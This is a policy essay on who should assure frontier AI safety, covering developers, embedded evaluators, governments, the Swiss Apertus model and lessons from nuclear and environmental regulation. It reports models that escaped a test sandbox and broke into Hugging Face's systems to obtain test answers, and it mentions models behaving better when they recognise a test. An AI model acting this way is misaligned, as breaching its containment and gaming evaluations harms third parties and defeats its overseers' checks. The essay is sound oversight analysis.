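Arguing that a model is trustworthy is harder still. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 3, 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers look for hidden faults. OpenAI says each method has limitations. For instance, a model may recognise a fixed test and behave better than it otherwise would.

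In September OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The main change is that OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Older practice concentrated on the decision to release a model.

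OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because models show new behaviour at each level of ability. That assessment is fair. Writing down the argument that a model is safe still exposes gaps in it, even when nobody can close them all.

### The argument for trusting the builder

The case for leaving safety assurance to the developer rests on three premises: the developer sees dangers before anyone else does, it can act on them because it controls the servers and the training, and it has good reason to act because an accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits and regulation. If all three are true, the developer seems the best party to assure safety.

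#### Seeing dangers first

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

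METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Sol on June 26. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every place it runs. An outsider with only the finished model cannot examine those procedures. Apollo does external testing itself and has an interest in more of it, but the incident supports its point about timing.

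OpenAI could monitor activity that outsiders could not, but it did not monitor all of it. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or other use of a model that involved tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which takes a noticeable amount of computing power.

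The premise therefore holds for access, since a developer can see more than anyone else. But how much it sees depends on where it has decided to look, and an outsider could usefully question that decision. METR did something like this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

#### Acting on them

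The evidence here favors the developer much more. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

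In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a job within seconds.

No regulator could have done this in July, because it would not have known which jobs to stop. But the second pause also shows how hard the problem was to fix. About a month after OpenAI announced tighter isolation on August 18, another model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's reach was also limited, since it could secure its own clusters but could not undo the intrusion at Hugging Face.

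#### Having a reason to

Companies have reasons to avoid accidents, and OpenAI accepted delays to its research when it paused. But it also has reasons to keep going. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI describes the pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposes shared rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. It does not say where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

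The same worry appears in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. The strength of OpenAI's safeguards therefore depends partly on how careful its least careful serious competitor is.

A company does have an incentive to be safe, but when a pause would be costly, the company itself has to decide whether its rules require one. The July incident forced OpenAI to make such a decision.

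### Whether OpenAI kept to its own thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

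Several specialists told Nolan that the July models seemed to meet the definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it did. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading, noting that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and tried different lines of attack. But Johnson also said OpenAI might avoid this conclusion because the words "all severity levels" could require more serious flaws than the models had used.

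OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Weeks later it wrote that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might be Critical. It said it had reached this conclusion on August 7 and presented it as separate from the incident. It then paused many jobs involving Astra, but some training and evaluation continued under the strictest controls. OpenAI has since released Astra.

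The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise on the July models. Johnson's point about severity concerns only one of the two conditions, and a model that attacks another company to get the answers to a test comes close to meeting the other, so the critics have the stronger argument on the text. OpenAI's position is stronger on Astra, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and by mid-August it had defined stricter requirements and was putting them in place. Still, a reader would have been wrong to take "halt further development" to mean that all work on the model would stop.

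A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when safety specialists accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it. After the July models reportedly worked alone for days, Johnson asked where the safeguards were.

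In both disputes, OpenAI wrote the rule, held most of the evidence and decided what the rule meant. It may have been right each time, but outsiders cannot make it explain its interpretation, and that explanation is a large part of what assurance should provide.

OpenAI's promise to halt development is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI relies on to meet its legal duties, has no equally explicit rule. It commits OpenAI not to *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is too high, and allows continued development when the risk is acceptable. One of the two models in the incident that raised the question had not been deployed to the public.

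Insofar as the premises of the argument for trusting the builder are true, the developer is the best source of evidence and the quickest to act. That does not justify letting it judge the safety of its own model, and the competitive pressure that OpenAI itself describes is a reason not to.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

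The two companies' terms turned out quite different.

| Assessor | Access | Who publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | METR | Certain sensitive details, by redaction. Anthropic has no veto over the report |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | Confidential information. OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
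| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff, for six people over four months | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
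| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

None of these arrangements lets the assessor veto training or release. Assessors can embarrass a company or reassure the public, but their power to do either depends on how much evidence they can show.

In its first large assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. From August to October, METR studied scores of unreleased models, training measurements and interviews with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before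 October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The assessment clarified a public statement by Anthropic. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have pointed this out without access to the private report.

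But readers cannot check METR's work in turn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR could still report where the redactions mattered and freely share its main conclusions about risk.

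Evidence of how a laboratory goes faster would also help its rivals go faster, so some of it should probably stay secret. An inspector bound to secrecy and answerable to the public could read all of it, which is a good argument for involving governments.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay came out before the access began, so it does not cover the November assessment, in which METR published a correction unwelcome to Anthropic. Its point about authority still holds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors work for an agency that can penalise the bank, and METR has no such independent authority over Anthropic.

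At OpenAI, the complaint is that the assessors see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

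Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will report which access requests the company declined. The restriction on internal models is more troubling than the narrow scope, because it would keep any finding about a model like the unreleased one in the July incident out of the public report. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full version, so the finding would at least reach a body with the power to act on it.

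Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but finds that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. That finding is correct on the published terms. However, under *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell an area that Apollo found safe from one that it never saw.

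### The October firings

Outside assessors also depend on employees who will tell them what to look at. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

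The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules on confidential information, and an employee could break them while raising a sound concern. The investigation's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly.

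Whoever was right, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator will be more careful with the next evaluator. The embedded assessors arrived five weeks later, under rules that route many conversations through OpenAI. Those rules may protect employees by making clear what they can discuss, but they also let the company know who is talking. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

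### Governments and the law

Government testing of private models began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US government's AI institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The American institute and its British counterpart, AISI, then tested models from both companies and published joint reports, but the 2024 agreements gave neither institute a veto over releases. Government testers can bring expertise that companies lack, particularly on nuclear weapons. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study that risk without classified information.

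Companies have since made more voluntary promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord. A company can keep this pledge and still decide much of what the auditor sees.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size. The law gives the state no power to approve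 a model before release. Developers also write the standard they must meet, so a developer that expects enforcement has a reason to write it loosely.

The European Union comes closest to having an outside body judge whether a model is safe. Under the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the company's models in Europe and has to keep a safety report on each one that poses systemic risk. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a provider that refuses. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers are mainly useful after release. They apply to models on the European market, but one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was not yet on any market.

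## Safety assurance when a state builds or adapts the model

Outside inspectors see what a company publishes and what a contract or law lets them demand. A state that trains and runs its own model has full access from the start, including to the weights, the logs, the failed tests and the versions that the public never uses. This appears to remove most of the obstacles that METR and the other assessors met.

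The argument for having the state build the model has four premises: a state answers to the people its systems could harm, it can inspect everything it owns, it knows the country's languages and laws, and it will enforce its safety rules on itself. If all four were true, a state could produce better evidence than a company and judge it more honestly. The premise about enforcement has the most evidence against it, and it is also the most important, because inspection and local knowledge make nobody safer unless someone acts on the findings.

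### Answering to the people at risk

A company answers first to its owners and customers, who may not be the people its model harms. Unlike shareholders, an elected government can lose office over a welfare system that wrongly cuts off benefits, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

Voters react to the failures they can see. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) points out that public managers must satisfy elected officials, voters and fellow professionals, and weigh regulatory duties against goals such as affordability. A safety test that delays a popular service hurts a minister politically right away, while voters don't see the accident it prevents. Elections therefore give a government more reason to avoid visible failures than to look for hidden ones.

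It may also be unclear which government is accountable. Singh and Sengupta note that India's central government owns the country's AI infrastructure and policy, while cultural acceptability and linguistic inclusion often fall to the states. If a national model gave bad medical advice in Tamil, a voter in Chennai could reasonably blame either. The premise is weak where people cannot vote a government out.

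### Inspecting Apertus

Apertus, the Swiss national model, best supports the claim that a state can inspect a model it owns. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, led the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which provided the computers (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). The team released models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with versions saved during training, the training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, and the tests, so an inspector can examine the model at each stage of its development.

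The team used only openly available text and excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to pages from earlier crawls as well. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

One experiment shows the value of this kind of access. To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens in each passage out of the learning process so that the model never learns the whole passage. To test this method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. It then gave the model 500 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 500.

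The method mostly worked, but the model could still recite some passages that also appeared elsewhere on the web. When two copies of a passage differed by even one token, the method hid different words in each, so the model could learn from one copy the words hidden in the other. Someone with only the weights could have detected the recitation but would have found it very hard to explain.

However, knowing a model's training data and code is not enough to tell how it will behave. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens or predict a model's answers from its training code, so the Swiss team needed the same kind of tests as other developers.

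#### The safety tests

HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests in eight classes, including cybercrime and biological weapons. The larger Apertus model produced harmful behaviour 10.3 percent of the time when testers made the requests directly, and 36.2 percent of the time when they used jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get around refusals. The smaller model did worse in both tests, at 16.2 and 39.0 percent.

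Apertus almost never produced toxic text in response to ordinary prompts (0.2 percent), but it was poor at recognising implied toxicity in other people's text. The larger Apertus model scored 70.3 on this and the smaller one 80.2, while all seven open-weight models from large companies scored 84 or more.

The team also tested the models by hand on weapons, dual-use science, medical disinformation, claims about private people, and propaganda in less common languages. It saw room for improvement but found no problem serious enough to delay the release.

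Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same tests on other models, several of which have public backing. ALLaM comes from Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, EuroLLM from an EU-funded project, Salamandra from Barcelona's public supercomputing centre, Teuken from a publicly funded German consortium, and Minerva from Sapienza University in Rome.

| Model | Harmful behaviour, direct requests (%) | Harmful behaviour, human jailbreaks (%) | Bias test (higher is better) |
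|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 |
| ALLaM 7B | 2.8 | 7.9 | 57.7 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 |
| Salamandra 7B | 10.3 | 15.4 | 63.9 |
| Minerva 7B | 23.8 | 35.9 | 45.7 |
| Teuken 7B | 53.3 | 43.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 29.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 11.6 | 12.1 | 78.4 |

Public backing is a poor predictor of how often a model refuses. ALLaM and Teuken are both publicly backed, yet ALLaM has the best refusal scores in the table and Teuken has the worst score on direct requests. The companies' models all do better on the bias test, but its questions are in English, so part of the gap may reflect how well a small model handles English. A low HarmBench score can also be misleading, because a model may simply not be capable enough to produce anything harmful.

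#### What kind of safety case this is

Clymer and colleagues list four arguments for safety cases, but only inability can give much support to the case for a model like Apertus. Anyone can remove the controls around a published model or retrain the model itself, so the argument has to be that it could not help much with a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one. HarmBench mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it is capable of giving such help. The hand tests on weapons come closer to measuring that capability. The best evidence of inability is probably that national models lag far behind the frontier, but this evidence will weaken if the countries paying for them catch up.

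The Swiss evidence has an advantage over OpenAI's because anyone can download the same model that people use, repeat the tests and dispute the results. But the people who built Apertus also ran the tests and decided that the results were good enough. Outsiders could show that they were wrong only after release, when nobody could recall the weights.

Other governments provide less evidence of safety assurance. Singapore publishes SEA-LION without safety alignment, leaving that work to its users. Further training can undo a model's refusals, so a state that adapts a foreign model has to test its own version even if the base model scored well. Singh and Sengupta find that India has no coordinated approach to managing models after release, which limits its ability to control updates, correct bias and check behaviour in use. Without such an approach, any safety case would be out of date after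 the first update.

A state can therefore own a system without being able to check it. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest opinion piece for the British technology trade association techUK, makes this argument about the armed forces. Its main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026, when the US military risked losing an AI system that it used across its operations. Anthropic thought that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the government disagreed, and the military had no independent way to evaluate the system. The same point applies to a system that a ministry owns, because a ministry without testers has to take the word of the team that built it.

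### Knowing the language and the law

A government with testers who speak the local language should find problems that a company testing in English would miss. Most safety research is in English and carries over poorly to other languages, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues note. Simply translating a harmful request has been an effective jailbreak.

The team tested how evenly Apertus behaves across languages using LinguaSafe, a benchmark that covers five kinds of harm in 12 languages and weights severe failures more heavily. Lower scores are better. Averaged over the five kinds of harm, the larger model's scores ranged from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, with English at 48.8. The smaller model scored worse in every language, ranging from about 49 to 53. Both models were weak on fairness.

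Apertus is thus no safer in English than in Bengali or Korean, which is good for a multilingual model, but its overall scores are less encouraging. Open-weight models in the original LinguaSafe study scored between 21 and 45, though the comparison is rough because that study calculated its scores differently. The Swiss team also reports problems with the benchmark.

For Switzerland, though, these results have a large gap. The 12 languages do not include German, French, Italian or Romansh, and the other benchmarks are in English, so the published scores do not measure how Apertus handles harmful requests in any of the country's four national languages. The team had the local knowledge, but it relied on ready-made safety benchmarks that did not cover these languages.

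The team used its local knowledge in other parts of the project. It wrote training examples in Romansh and a set of questions about Switzerland. It also drew up a Swiss AI Charter and trained the model to follow the charter's values on controversial topics. The team's list of possible harms includes undermining humanitarian or international efforts, a natural concern for the country where the Red Cross is based. Two of the project's advisers came from the law firm Vischer, and the team designed the training data to comply with the EU's AI Act.

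A company can also hire linguists and lawyers, but it often has no commercial reason to do so for a small language. Romansh speakers will never bring in much subscription revenue, so if anyone pays for safety testing in Romansh, it will probably be a government.

It is still unclear whether a national model beats the leading private ones in its own country. All 20 models in the Apertus safety comparison have published weights, so the comparison leaves out the hosted models that a Swiss ministry might otherwise buy. The team found Apertus the strongest of the fully open models on multilingual benchmarks, and in several settings it beat models that publish only their weights. However, these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, and Apertus was compared only with other open models. The translation test in Ticino has the same limitation.

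Whether a national model can be as safe as the best hosted models probably depends on the language. The hosted models are so far ahead in general ability that a national model will have trouble matching them in German or French, but it has a much better chance in Romansh. Before claiming that its own model is safer for its citizens, a government should run a fairly inexpensive test in which native speakers put the same few hundred difficult requests to both models.

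### Safeguards and published weights

Classifiers and account monitoring run on a provider's servers, so downloaded weights do not include them. The only safeguard in the weights is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and anyone with a copy can remove it with further training.

The Swiss team did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks because it thinks each service should handle them with guardrails around the model. It also warns that organisations should deploy Apertus only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". A canton or hospital that runs the model therefore takes on much of the safety work that a company like Anthropic does for its hosted customers, and many will have no staff who know how to do it.

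The team instead filtered the training data, reasoning that nobody can extract knowledge the model never acquired. That approach is sensible for an open model, but the filters targeted personal information, toxic language and text from sites that had opted out, so they do little to keep out hazardous science.

The 2025 results also show that open-weight models differ widely in safety before anyone tampers with them. On the human jailbreaks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B produced harmful behaviour 10.1 percent of the time, while Google's Gemma 3 27B did so 53.5 percent. Singapore has built versions of its national model on both the Qwen and Gemma families, so its choice of base model could affect safety considerably. The difference matters for ordinary users and casual misuse, but much less for a determined attacker, who can retrain either model.

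A builder that publishes its weights also can no longer monitor how people use them. The Swiss project has a public system for reporting bad answers, but someone using the model to write propaganda will not report it. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and its team worries that such models could make influence campaigns easier in languages where these campaigns used to be impractical. Most of the people affected will not be Swiss and will have no vote in Switzerland.

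These problems come from publishing the weights, not from state ownership. A state could train a model, keep the weights on its own servers and add classifiers and monitoring, as a company does. It would then lose the openness that made Apertus so easy to inspect. Letting selected inspectors see the weights and data, on terms much like those Anthropic offers METR, would restore some of that openness.

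A state that only adapts an open-weight model has an easier choice about whether to publish its version. The original is already public, so publishing the adapted version adds little risk of misuse unless the new training has made the model more dangerous.

### Whether governments obey their own rules

The best evidence for the premise about enforcement comes from environmental law, where public and private bodies have had to follow the same rules for decades. Konisky and Teodoro theorise that an organisation complies with a rule when complying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. Public agencies tend to pay more to comply, because their managers need politicians to approve the money, while a firm can usually pass the cost on to its customers. Agencies also have less to lose from a violation, because they rarely face competition or closure and have political allies who can help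 them win an exemption.

A regulator that fines a public hospital takes money from the public it is supposed to protect. It can also rarely close down a public body that breaks the rules. According to the study, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business.

The study tested the theory in industries where public and private bodies do nearly the same work. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 percent of these utilities. The analysis controlled for earlier violations, differences between states and years, local poverty and income, and facility features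 such as size.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | No |
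| Fine after a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are expressed relative to the average, and some are small in absolute terms. For the Clean Air Act, public ownership raised the chance of a breach in a given year by only about one percentage point. When the study widened the clean-air comparison to all types of large facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Ownership is also not random. Public hospitals, for example, often treat patients whom nobody else will take, and the analysis can only partly adjust for that.

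The drinking-water results are the most relevant to AI. A dirty river can cause a health violation whoever owns the utility. A monitoring violation usually means staff failed to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time. Safety assurance for AI consists largely of this kind of testing and reporting, which is where public utilities fell furthest behind.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Davies and Probst found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act and made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant noncompliance. They caution, however, that poor data makes it difficult to compare the two sectors fully.

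#### How far this applies to AI

The percentages in these studies do not carry over to government AI projects. The public and private facilities studied faced the same outside regulator, which could inspect and fine them. Such a project may have no outside regulator, in which case the record of public utilities is probably too optimistic a guide to its safety.

However, the theory assumes that penalties deter private firms. The fines under California's AI law are too small to deter a leading laboratory, so public and private AI builders may both comply poorly, and the difference between them may be smaller than it was for power plants.

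The political part of the theory applies better to AI. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, fought two environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam. After it lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, Congress exempted the dam. A national AI model that a prime minister has launched as a matter of pride would have similar political allies.

The exemption could also be less visible if it came from a compute threshold. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold in California's law. A government that copied that threshold would exempt a model like this from its own rules. That may be reasonable for a model so far behind the frontier, but the government would benefit from a threshold it set itself.

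Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky considers privatisation a possible solution but "not the only solution". Better incentives for public agencies and more help with compliance could also work, so none of this means that governments should leave everything to companies.

#### The nuclear comparison

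Nuclear power seems to offer a similar test. From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity.

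However, the study does not compare public owners with private ones. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities, so the reactors mostly went from one kind of private owner to another. The new owners earned money differently, selling power at market prices rather than at regulated prices based on their costs.

Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller when Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their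 criticisms in *Comment*.

The best-supported conclusion is that selling electricity at market prices did not make the reactors visibly less safe, but it is much less certain that doing so made them safer. Nobody can measure how it changed the most important risk, that of a catastrophic accident.

Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an idle reactor earned them nothing, while the old owners recovered their costs whether or not it ran. This incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. A company that hosts a model has a similar reason to avoid a shutdown, since it loses revenue every day the model is off, but no regulator has to approve its models before release. A state project funded by a fixed grant is more like the old owners, because its budget continues whether or not the model is running. A shutdown therefore hurts its users more than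 the project.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

A 1954 law required a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both to encourage nuclear power and to ensure its safety, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Our History*. The NRC later took over the AEC's regulatory role.

The dispute over emergency cooling shows the problem with this arrangement most clearly. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that the building around one might not contain a meltdown. Safety then depended on a system that would flood the core with water if the normal coolant escaped, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work. The AEC had planned a test reactor to find out. According to the NRC, the AEC took money from that project and other safety research to develop the fast breeder reactor, which it regarded as a national priority.

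In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests with a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests were a poor imitation of a real reactor, and the AEC's regulatory staff did not think they proved that existing designs were faulty. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

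This is a serious problem for the argument that the state should build the model. The AEC owned the test site, had excellent engineers and answered to elected politicians. It found the warning sign itself, but because of its interest in the technology, it kept the information from the people who were supposed to judge it. It also issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Public hearings on those rules later took 135 days and led to small but important changes.

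Eventually both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory and development work separated. President Ford signed the law that did this on October 11, 1974, and the commission's successors began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a new energy research agency took over development. Safety was not the only motive, since Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up reactor licensing.

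The NRC describes its judgment as "less susceptible to being overridden by developmental priorities" than that of the AEC's regulatory staff. This is the NRC's view of itself, but it is plausible because its staff no longer worked for an organisation that wanted to build breeder reactors. There is no good measure of how much safer the AEC's split made reactors. Two months after the NRC opened, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the TVA's Browns Ferry plant that burned for more than seven hours. In 1979 about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island. Neither accident is strong evidence about the effect of the split, because both plants dated from the AEC years.

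The case for separating safety oversight from development is stronger for state-built AI than it was for nuclear power. Most of the reactors the Atomic Energy Commission licensed belonged to other organizations, whereas a government that assessed a national model it had trained would be judging its own work. Separation would give the test results to people who lose nothing by publishing them, though it would not make the tests more accurate.

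In a small country, it would be difficult to find experts who had no part in building the model. Apertus drew contributors from EPFL, ETH Zurich, the universities of Zurich and Bern and several other Swiss institutions, so a Swiss regulator might struggle to hire independent experts. Even Britain, which has a government institute for testing frontier models, has too few testers, according to techUK. Its defence ministry alone has more than 400 AI projects under way.

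A small country could instead ask another government's institute or a foreign nonprofit to test its model. Apertus is open enough for anyone to test it without permission. But a foreign tester can only publish its findings, so Switzerland would still have to give someone outside the project the authority to block the release of the next version.

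## Capital and running costs

Hiring an outside tester is one of the cheaper things a government can do about AI. Building data centres, training models and running them all cost far more. A data centre requires a large payment at the start and another every few years, when its chips wear out or become outdated. Training each new model also requires a large payment, while running costs grow with use. Safety work has both a fixed cost for each model and a cost that grows with use.

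Published figures often mix capital and running costs. Anthropic rents data centres, so part of what a cloud company spends on building them appears again in Anthropic's accounts as rent, and adding the two figures counts that part twice.

### What the leading companies spend

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes xAI, up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at up to $828 billion. These forecasts include some projects that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

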